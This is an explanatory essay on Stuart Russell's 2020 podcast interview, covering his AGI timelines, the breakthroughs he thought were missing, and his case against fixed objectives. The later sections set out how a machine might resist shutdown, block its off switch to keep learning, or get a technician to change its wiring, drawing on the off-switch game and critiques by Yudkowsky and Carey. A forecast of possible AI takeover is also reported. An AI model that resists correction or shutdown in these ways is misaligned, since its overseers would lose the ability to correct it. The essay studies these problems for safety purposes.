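# Stuart Russell's 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast on human-level AI: its timing, the missing breakthroughs and the danger of fixed objectives

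## What Russell said about when human-level AI would arrive

Stuart Russell is an English-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded a research group called the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995 and still used in universities around the world. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2025, according to *Stuart Russell*, his World Economic Forum biography. In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published in October 2019, Russell argued that the usual way of building artificial intelligence (AI), giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, becomes dangerous as machines become more capable. On 22 June 2020 the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about the world's most pressing problems, released a two-hour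 conversation about the book between Russell and the host, Robert Wiblin.

Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Many researchers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing, and "superintelligent AI" for systems that go well beyond people. Russell gave no test for human-level AI in the interview. Two techniques come up often in discussions of how to reach it. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next word of a text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Companies now combine the two. As Russell explained in 2023 on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, they employ thousands of people to rank a language model's answers as good or bad,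 and use the rankings to steer its behaviour.

Wiblin and Russell recorded the interview some time before its release. Wiblin says that the book came out in October "last year", so they spoke in 2020. Russell had sent the fourth edition of his textbook to the publisher the day before. He mentions web memes that blamed a pandemic on a laboratory accident, which fits the first months of that year, and his example of a machine that writes plausible text is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI announced its successor GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, at the end of May 2020. Russell very probably gave his views on timing without having seen it.

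### The answer in the interview

Wiblin's last question was when human-level AI would arrive. He said that forecasts varied widely and that agnosticism seemed sensible, but asked for Russell's impression anyway. Russell said that he generally prefers not to answer because people take the answer out of context. He said human-level AI was "a fair way off" and described himself as "more conservative than the typical AI researcher". He found it strange that people called him the alarmist when most researchers expected human-level AI sooner than he did.

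He then rejected the question's assumption that AI climbs a single scale of intelligence and at some point passes the human level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at decimal arithmetic and useless at everything else. He thought image search was also superhuman by 2020 and much broader in scope, and he expected language to follow over the next ten years. Capabilities broaden in irregular bursts, and once one has broadened, people use it on a massive scale because it is profitable. AI will therefore have large effects on the world before it is completely general, and Russell wanted people to anticipate these partial breakthroughs.

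This part of the answer matters more in practice than the phrase "a fair way off". Earlier in the interview, while discussing jobs, Russell had said that if people expect a big problem in thirty years, decades of research and educational reform need to start immediately. He also allowed that general-purpose AI might never be built, although he saw no plausible obstacle beyond about half a dozen hard research problems.

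### The eighty-year figure

Russell gives no number in the interview, but chapter 3 of his book recounts an answer he gave at the World Economic Forum's 2015 meeting in Davos, when someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing remarks to anyone present, and Russell still prefaced his reply with "Strictly off the record". He said that, barring catastrophes, it would probably happen in the lifetime of his children, who were quite young and, thanks to medicine, might live much longer than many of the people in the room. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article that named him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about "sociopathic" robots overrunning the human race within a generation. That experience probably helps explain why he was wary of Wiblin's question five years later.

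He then puts a figure on the remark, giving "My timeline of, say, eighty years", and calls this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's timeline. He told Wiblin the same thing almost word for word, so he very likely had the eighty years in mind when he said "a fair way off". Eighty years runs to 2095 if counted from Davos and to 2099 if counted from the book.

Russell gave the figure for superintelligent AI, while Wiblin had asked about human-level capabilities, which would presumably come first. The figure also grew out of Russell's Davos remark that something would *probably* happen *within* a period. Someone who believes that could have a best guess of fifty years or of seventy, so the remark doesn't establish Russell's best guess.

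The comparison with other researchers has the same difficulty. Russell writes that in recent surveys most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, and he compares this with his own figure for superintelligence as if both were forecasts of the same thing. The survey results were also very sensitive to wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their pooled answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the pooled date moved to about 2138. Russell's figure falls between the two dates, so whether he was more conservative than his colleagues depends on which question is used.

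### Why he distrusted dates

Russell gives three reasons in the book for usually refusing to name a date. The first is that experts' past predictions have been wrong. Two founders of the field expected progress to be faster than it was. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Experts have also underestimated progress. Some had predicted that no program would beat the best human players at the board game Go until 2097, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017.

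His second reason is that there is no clear threshold. Machines already exceed people in some areas, those areas will expand, and systems that are superhuman at only some of what people do will raise many of the problems of a fully general system. Third, he thinks the arrival of superintelligent AI is inherently unpredictable because it depends on new ideas. He cites John McCarthy, a co-organiser of the 1956 workshop that launched the field, who said in 1977 that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

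In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses an example from nuclear physics to show how suddenly an idea can come. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, probably the most distinguished nuclear physicist alive, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* in London the next morning. He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in under twenty-four hours.

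"Essentially solved" gives Szilard too much credit. He had the principle in 1933, but he knew of no element in which it would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the fission of uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. The story is good evidence that a new idea can undermine an eminent expert's "never" by the next day. It is much weaker evidence that a technology can appear overnight, since nine years passed between Szilard's walk and the reactor.

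Russell said that if AI needed only one more idea of Szilard's kind, superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly, while everyone was unprepared. He was fairly confident of "some breathing space" because it needed several. A toy calculation shows how much the timing depends on the number of missing breakthroughs and on whether researchers can work on them at the same time. Suppose that a breakthrough takes ten years on average and has the same chance of arriving each month until it does. If only one is missing, the chance that it arrives within twenty years is about 86%. If six are missing, the chance that all of them arrive in that time is below 2% if each has to wait for the one before, and about 42% if researchers can work on all six at once. Russell gives no rates and does not say how far the problems depend on one another, so his breathing space could be a couple of decades or most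 of a century.

### What he has said since

In the 2023 interview on Radio Davos, a few months after ChatGPT made language models famous, Russell gave no date for human-level AI. He had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said these models were not AGI as far as anyone could tell, because they did not seem to keep a consistent internal picture of the world. He thought they were "a piece of the puzzle", though nobody knew the piece's shape or which other pieces would fit around it. He was more positive about them than he had been about GPT-2 in 2020, when he told Wiblin that producing plausible text was no breakthrough in itself.

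His fullest later statement dates from 4 December 2025, when Steven Bartlett interviewed him for *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of The Diary Of A CEO. Bartlett read out predictions by the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before 2030, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind between 2030 and 2035, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in about five years, Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk in the 2020s. People sometimes associate these dates with Russell because he was the guest. Russell replied, "I actually think it'll take longer", and named no year in that exchange. He said engineers could make machines ten times bigger and faster, but the world already had far more computing power than AGI needs, perhaps a thousand times more, and still didn't understand how to build it.

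Russell had become more confident that AGI would arrive at all. When Bartlett asked whether it would come at some point in the coming decades, Russell called that "virtually certain", barring a nuclear war or a decision to hold back. In 2015 he had said "probably" about a child's lifetime. The two remarks concern different milestones, and "the coming decades" was Bartlett's phrase, so the change can't be used to calculate a new date, but it still looks like a move towards earlier arrival. Russell also set a high bar for AGI. Bartlett had defined it as understanding the world as well as a person does, and Russell added that such a system should be able to operate robots.

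Four years earlier he had told an interviewer that his worry about AI as a threat to human existence was not a "visceral fear", the interviewer recalled in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). By the time he spoke to Bartlett, he said he was working 80 or 100 hours a week on the problem, although he could have retired. Yet on 13 February 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the conversation, *Stuart Russell* (2026), he told the AI Futures podcast that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that the industry was stuck in an impoverished paradigm whose limits it had hidden by building bigger models. His 2019 book also used the phrase "several major breakthroughs", so his view of how many ideas were missing had hardly changed in seven years. His urgency need not depend on AGI arriving soon, since the partly general systems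 he had described to Wiblin do harm or good even before the last breakthrough.

### Set against the forecasts of 2026

Other people's expectations changed a great deal during 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how he set out early in the year to explain why everyone's timelines were getting longer, only for the trend to reverse just as he finished his research. In a conversation recorded on 2 July (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord still thought that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI systems improving their own successors would probably not cause an intelligence explosion.

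By the autumn, the short forecasts had become more prominent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to a report on AI's growing role in AI research, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also devoted a section to the many sceptics. The next day, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

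The table sets some of these forecasts beside Russell's. They concern different milestones, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Time of forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 2015 and 2019 | Superintelligent AI | Within about eighty years (2095 to 2099) |
| Surveyed researchers, according to Russell | 2019 | Human-level AI | Around mid-century |
| Company heads on Bartlett's list | December 2025 | AGI | 2026 to 2035 |
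| Ord, in conversation with Wiblin | July 2026 | AGI | Could easily be more than a decade away |
| Christiano, according to Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Possible takeover by AI systems | Within six to twelve months |
| Patel, according to Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI can speed up AI research. Croxton describes a possible runaway loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it further, and Ord doubts that such a loop would run away. Russell took a middle position in 2020. He told Wiblin that the argument for an intelligence explosion appeared to be correct in the abstract, but that diminishing returns could make progress level off, and that he had chosen not to base his book on the argument. If AI systems do begin to find the missing ideas themselves, a long estimate like his becomes hard to defend,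 however many ideas are missing.

Some of Russell's statements are easier to check than others. "A fair way off" has no date or test, so it could be made to fit almost any outcome. His remark in the book that success was "quite unlikely" in the next few years has a rough date, and it held, since nobody built superintelligent AI in the early 2020s. His claim to be more conservative than others can also be checked. It was true in 2020 according to the surveys he had in mind, and in December 2025 his estimate was still later than those of the company heads.

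About a seventh of the eighty years has passed if they are counted from Davos, and about an eleventh if they are counted from the book. If Patel is right, the eighty-year figure, read as a best guess, will have been at least sixty-five years too long. The remark at Davos would still come true, since 2030 falls well within the lifetime of Russell's children.

His claim that there is no single scale has held up better than any of the dates. Wiblin's examples for 2026 include a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI systems that still struggle to run a business.

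## The breakthroughs Russell thought were missing

Russell expected human-level AI to take a long time because he thought it still needed several new ideas. In the interview transcript, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Wiblin reads out a list of four before Russell speaks: understanding language and common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity, which means choosing what to think about next. Wiblin took the list from Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*. Shah was then a doctoral student at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

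Russell says only that there are "another half dozen" hard problems, which he describes in the book. He expects researchers to solve them because they can watch how their systems fail and work on the cause. He adds that a new problem may well turn up afterwards, but he thinks a system without those half dozen weaknesses could already design and run a big military campaign, or plan how a multinational company might take over the world.

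"Half a dozen" is a loose count. In a February 2020 interview with Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York, Russell named three open problems: combining knowledge with learning, making decisions over long timescales, and building concepts on top of concepts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, names a slightly different three. None of the lists includes a test for when a problem counts as solved. Wiblin also changed the meaning of one item on the podcast, rephrasing Shah's "discovering hierarchy" as working out the hierarchy in a set of ideas. The hierarchy in Russell's book is one of actions, which is a different and more practical problem.

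### Language and common sense

Russell told Carnegie Council that the digital assistants of 2020 could turn a question into a search query but could not hold a conversation. They did not know who their owner's children were, where the children went to school, or what a parent is supposed to do when one of them breaks an arm there. Hardly anyone writes down that the parent will probably have to leave work, because it is common sense.

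Russell thought AI researchers underestimated what success would mean. He told Wiblin that they may spend twenty years getting software to read one textbook without noticing that software that can really read one can read every textbook in every subject within hours.

Progress on this item has been the easiest to measure. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a test of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. GPT-3 answered about 44% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86% for GPT-4. By late 2026 people were using such systems for work that needs close reading as well as recall. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, mentions a historian who used an OpenAI model to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. Nobody would have tried this with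 GPT-2, but it is a single case and the attribution is only likely.

The interview's only dated forecast is also about language. Russell said that within the next ten years, so by 2030, machines would be able to extract information from everything humans have written, but would not be as good as a person at reading a text, understanding it in depth and fitting it into a view of the world.

The first half of the forecast came true early. In his 2022 essay, Russell still wrote only that search engines might one day answer questions by reading almost everything ever written and understanding it "in a shallow sense". Microsoft added such answers to its search engine in February 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since much writing is private or exists only on paper, but the forecast deserves to count as correct.

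The second half was too cautious. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and it is hard to see how it could have done so with only a shallow grasp of the mathematics it had read. The part about fitting a text into a view of the world still holds, because a model can discuss a book well while the book is in its context but retain nothing once the conversation ends.

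Russell was also wrong about how the advance would come. He expected progress from combining language technologies that were starting to mature, but it came mostly from much larger relatives of GPT-2, which companies trained further on human feedback.

### Learning that builds on itself

Children learn to count, use counting to learn addition, and later use addition to learn algebra. Scientists also build on earlier knowledge, over centuries. The physicists who detected gravitational waves in 2015 relied on Einstein's theory and on decades of work with lasers. Without that knowledge, nobody could have found the signal in the detector's raw output. Shah compares this missing breakthrough with the way human cultures accumulate knowledge.

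Machines in 2020 were poor at learning from few examples. Russell told Carnegie Council that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book, whereas a vision system needed thousands or millions of examples of each concept.

Mathematics is a good place to look for improvement, because a long proof is built from definitions and intermediate results that rest on earlier ones. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They produced it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 within days. Part of this 99.6% reduction presumably came from finding more general intermediate results that replaced many special ones,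 although some of the original may have been repetition.

Human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The accumulation also happens mainly within a project. Companies normally fix the strengths of a network's connections when training ends. A model can take notes during a week's work and reread them, but its network doesn't change, whereas a new employee would have learned something about the job. Lessons from that week may reach the next version of the model months later, if engineers include them in the training data.

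### Discovering useful actions

Russell considered this "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". A robot that sends commands to its motors ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, and no method of looking ahead can search through sequences that long. People manage because they plan in larger units, such as going to the airport or checking in, and fill in the details later.

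The book's example is a robot that has to learn to stand up. Usually, an engineer rewards the robot for getting its head as far from the ground as possible, and it learns to stand through reinforcement learning. But this relies on the engineer already knowing what standing up is and why it is worth learning. Russell wanted the robot to find out for itself that standing up is "a thing", an action that is useful for walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls. He suspected that the complete answer was still missing, but thought it could come at any moment if someone combined existing ideas in the right way.

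One measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimated the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 and around 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires breaking the work into parts and keeping track of them.

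It isn't clear that this solves Russell's problem. Language models learned the concept of standing up from us rather than discovering it themselves. Human language already contains names for most of the actions people have found useful, including "book a flight" and "write a test for the code". This shortcut may be good enough for practical purposes. It would fail where the useful action has no name yet, though a system that invents new intermediate results in mathematics is at least doing something similar to what Russell had in mind.

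### Deciding what to think about

Russell worked on this problem long before his book for general readers. He and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with a cost in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). A further stretch of thought is worthwhile if

expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the best option now > cost of the time.

Suppose a chess player has a move worth 10 points, and another minute of analysis has a 20% chance of finding one worth 15. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so the player should keep thinking only if using the minute does less than 1 point of harm. This choice is harder in real life than in chess because there are so many things to think about, and estimating the value of thinking about each one also takes thought.

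AlphaGo handled a narrow version of the problem by spending most of its search on promising moves. Language models in 2020 barely handled it. GPT-2 did about the same amount of computation for each word it produced, whether someone asked for the capital of France or a proof.

That changed with reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer and write more of it when a question is hard. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment in which its engineers trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers in a required format, without giving it examples of how to reason. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its written reasoning also became much longer, although the engineers had not specified a length. This looks rather like the kind of advance Russell expected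 for the robot, since it combined two existing ideas, language models and reinforcement learning.

Such a model allocates its effort on a question somebody has given it, but VentureBeat's remark about who sets the agenda suggests that people still mostly decide which questions deserve a month of work.

### Algorithms against hardware

Russell wrote that "it's not hardware that is holding AI back; it's software," and his whole list rests on that claim. He thought faster machines would mainly help researchers finish their experiments sooner. Shah disagreed in his summary of the book. He could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell described, and he thought this belief implicitly drove the research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

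The months around the interview produced strong evidence for scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, depends on the computing power C that goes into training. When engineers divided the computing power well between a larger model and longer training, they found

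loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. The returns diminish steeply, but the curve was so regular that companies could plan around it. Small reductions in the loss could also bring large changes in ability. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 nearly the same design as GPT-2. They reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) that the full-size model added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version built on the same ideas but about a thirteenth of the size did so only about half the time.

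More recent evidence favours algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, achieving the same result would take about one thirty-sixth as much computing after two years.

The Stanford AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its latest panel, which includes Russell's co-author Peter Norvig, gives scale more credit. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's view that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is now running short and computing for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

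So Russell was right that software matters enormously. But the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated covers every way of getting more out of the same computing power, and much of it consists of many modest improvements to training methods and data. Russell meant conceptual breakthroughs on the order of Szilard's chain reaction. Apart from reasoning models, it is hard to name one since 2020. Hardware and software progress are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which require computing power.

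### Circuits against programs

None of this had changed Russell's mind by February 2026, when he told the AI Futures podcast that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away. *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a news report from the same month, quotes him as saying, "I've never really bought into this scaling argument." According to Stellar Moments, he said people had first expected bigger language models to be enough, then switched to scaling up reasoning models when the returns diminished. He thought they were wrong both times. He compared investors to people who see a steam generator the size of a living room and decide to keep enlarging it until it is a gigawatt power station.

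Russell's technical argument is that since 2012 the field has almost exclusively trained circuits, and that programs are far more expressive. A circuit passes signals through a fixed arrangement of parts, while a program can repeat a step as many times as necessary. For example, a few lines of code can add numbers of any length column by column, but a circuit that adds ten-digit numbers has to be made larger to add twenty-digit ones. A network that has to represent a general rule as a circuit may need a huge number of examples to cover cases that one short program would handle, and may still get the unusual ones wrong.

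The board game Go is a good example. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, empty points next to it, and a short program can count these for a group of any shape. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discusses an attack that lets strong human players beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, by surrounding a group that itself surrounds another. Russell co-authored the research paper on the attack. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that its network had learned a way of counting liberties that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a ring. This explanation is incomplete, since KataGo solves simpler problems of the same kind. Still, a network that played far better than nearly all humans seems not to have properly learned one of the game's basic concepts.

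The best reply is that a modern language model is more than a circuit. It can repeat steps, because it writes a word, reads what it has written and goes through the network again. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can solve only a limited class of problems in a single pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if a transformer can write down intermediate steps, and their number can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Models can also write and run programs, as coding agents do.

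This answers the claim about what such systems can express, but it does not show that they will learn the right rule from a reasonable amount of data. Russell has a stronger case there. He said in February that people can learn from four or five examples what current systems might need four or five billion to learn. Brown and colleagues had already complicated that comparison in 2020 by showing that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions. But GPT-3 could do this only after training on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime.

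Other experts doubted that progress would stop. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), an article from January, quotes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio calling a stall an unlikely, minority scenario. Progress continued for the rest of the year, as he expected. VentureBeat reports that in ten days of November, AI systems helped produce the Riemann proof, two nearly simultaneous proofs separating major complexity classes, and a steady stream of solutions to combinatorics problems, some of them from a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop.

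Russell could reply that better algorithms, not just bigger circuits, made these results possible. He could also point out that a computer can check a proof line by line, which gives a model a clear signal of whether it has succeeded, and that running a business or teaching a class provides no comparable signal. The November results leave open whether AGI needs several more breakthroughs, but they are much harder to reconcile with his claim, in the February news report, that the industry had hit a wall of diminishing returns.

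## Why Russell thought fixed objectives unsafe, and what he proposed instead

Russell was worried about an ordinary feature of how engineers design AI, which he thought would become more dangerous as the systems improved. His argument doesn't depend on when the missing breakthroughs arrive or on machines becoming conscious. He told Wiblin that professional philosophers had read his book, talked to him for an hour or two and still reported machine consciousness as his fear.

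### From a wrong objective to a machine that resists shutdown

In what Russell calls the standard model, people fix an objective in advance and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. The objective may be a reward to maximise, a goal to reach or a cost to minimise. Statistics, control engineering and economics use the same model, which treats the objective as correct and fully known.

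People are bad at writing such objectives. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and so his food and his daughter did too. Russell's favourite technical example comes from Karl Sims, who used simulated evolution in the early 1990s to design virtual creatures. Sims wanted creatures that could run, so he scored them by how fast their centre of mass moved. According to Russell, evolution produced enormously tall creatures that fell over. Falling scores very well by that measure. When a uniform pole 100 metres tall topples, its centre of mass hits the ground at about 27 metres per second, roughly the speed of a sprinting cheetah. Sims could fix his scoring rule by letting each creature collapse before he measured its speed, because he could run the simulation again.

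A more capable machine with the wrong objective is just better at achieving it. The standard model also gives the machine no reason to check whether its objective is right. Russell pointed out that many systems trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective. The reward shaped them during training, but they can't wonder whether it was the right one, just as Wiblin's coffee grinder can't wonder about coffee. Engineers can train the same program to win at chess or to lose as fast as possible.

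The last step of the argument is that a machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If someone switches off a robot sent for coffee, the coffee doesn't arrive, so preventing the shutdown serves the robot's objective even if it has no survival instinct. This applies mainly to capable systems that plan ahead, because the machine must be able to foresee its shutdown and act to prevent it, which Sims's creatures couldn't do.

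### The revised model

Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The first principle has practical consequences, even though it sounds empty. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a separate duty of self-preservation, which Russell considers unnecessary because a machine that is useful to people already has a reason to keep itself in working order. A good machine would also sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, because people prefer not to become helpless. But Russell credits the second principle with the safety benefits.

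The third relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward. Russell's example is a person who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. Anyone watching assumes that the person wants cash. But when the person steps back and repeats this, and a camera crew comes into view, the best explanation is that they are acting in a film.

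Some invented numbers show how a machine could make the same inference. Suppose it initially gives a withdrawal a 98% probability and a film scene 2%. People making a withdrawal repeat the whole performance 1% of the time, and actors do so half the time. After the repetition, the two explanations have weights of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the film is slightly more likely even before the camera appears.

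The mathematical form of the revised model is an assistance game, in which the person and the machine are both players. Both work for the person's benefit, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine can gain by asking questions and the person by teaching. Russell gives the everyday example of an airline website that asks whether a customer prefers an aisle or a window seat.

Russell acknowledged that behaviour is an imperfect guide to preferences. People burn fossil fuels, for example, without preferring an uninhabitable planet. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that includes replies from Russell, argues that people hardly have consistent preferences to discover. Somebody therefore has to choose the rules for interpreting their behaviour and get those right first time, so the original problem seems to recur in the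 choice of rules. Russell replied that this is still progress, because guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless but writing down a method for finding it is not. The comparison is helpful, but nobody has proved that a method for inferring human preferences works, as mathematicians can for square roots.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, examines whether uncertainty makes a machine accept being switched off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields the average of U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring yields the average of max(U, 0). That is never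 lower than the yield of the other two options, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and deferring yields 8. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring yields 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. The table compares this case with one in which the robot is 99% sure the action is good.

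| | 80% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 8 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 8 − 12e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Deferring is best while e is below | 33% | about 2% |

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's version, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring to them. The general pattern is the same, and sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

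Designers need the robot to be exactly as uncertain about what people want as its evidence justifies. Making it as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless.

### Whether the deference would last

Many of Russell's critics worry about the right-hand column of the table. The more the robot learns, the closer to faultless the person must be for deferring to be worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this worry into what he calls the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that, besides acting or deferring, a machine can prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until there is nothing useful left to learn, and then do what it has concluded is best.

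In the example, a robot that first studies the true value of U gets 8 points, minus any points lost by doing the study. A robot that defers to someone who is wrong a tenth of the time gets 6.8. Blocking the switch is therefore better whenever the study loses the robot less than 1.2 points, and a robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this gap. They wrote that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

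Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, identifies a separate weakness, present before the machine has learned anything. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In one of his games there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted the machine's idea of what people might value, and the error does damage half the time. In those 5% of cases the machine takes an action that loses the person 50 points, whatever the person orders. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the best outcome is worth. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it would be a mistake. Forcing the machine to obey the switch helps, but not once Carey gives the machine a way to avoid the place where the switch works. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough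 for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that a machine could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had initially given the truth zero probability. If they had excluded the exact truth but allowed for something 0.1% different, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He added that waiting and watching is itself an action, and that a machine should defer about that too unless it knows waiting is harmless. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people can currently write down would end up far from human values, and that the machine would stop deferring well before it was certain, once more evidence was no longer worth gathering.

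The post seems right that the main question is whether the machine could form a wrong picture of human preferences that it can't correct. If that can't happen, a machine that stops deferring has merely learned when it knows better, like the car with the toddler. Carey's sign error shows that a small mistake could leave the machine with such a picture. Uncertainty makes a machine easier to correct while it is learning, but designers still have to get the learning rule approximately right.

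Russell told Wiblin that the three principles already have visible loopholes. One of the biggest, he said, comes from treating the machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, when it actually runs on hardware in that world. A machine could ask a technician to change its wiring or replace a chip, thereby altering itself in a way the theory doesn't account for. Computer security has the same problem. A code may take billions of years to break, but a spy can get around it by bouncing a laser off the window of the room where someone is typing.

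### Objections in the interview

Wiblin also asked about people who thought the danger was exaggerated. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, expected a safety-minded society to fix problems as they arose, and had cited Russell as an expert who wasn't worried. Russell said that noticing problems is part of a safety culture. He compared Pinker's position to telling witnesses of an accident not to call an ambulance because somebody is bound to call one.

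Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told Russell online that nobody would be so stupid as to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. Russell asked about Facebook's recommender system, which had maximised clicks. By Russell's account, LeCun replied that the company had stopped using that objective because it was the wrong one. That reply supported Russell's point, although the company's change also gives some support to people who expect mistakes to lead to corrections.

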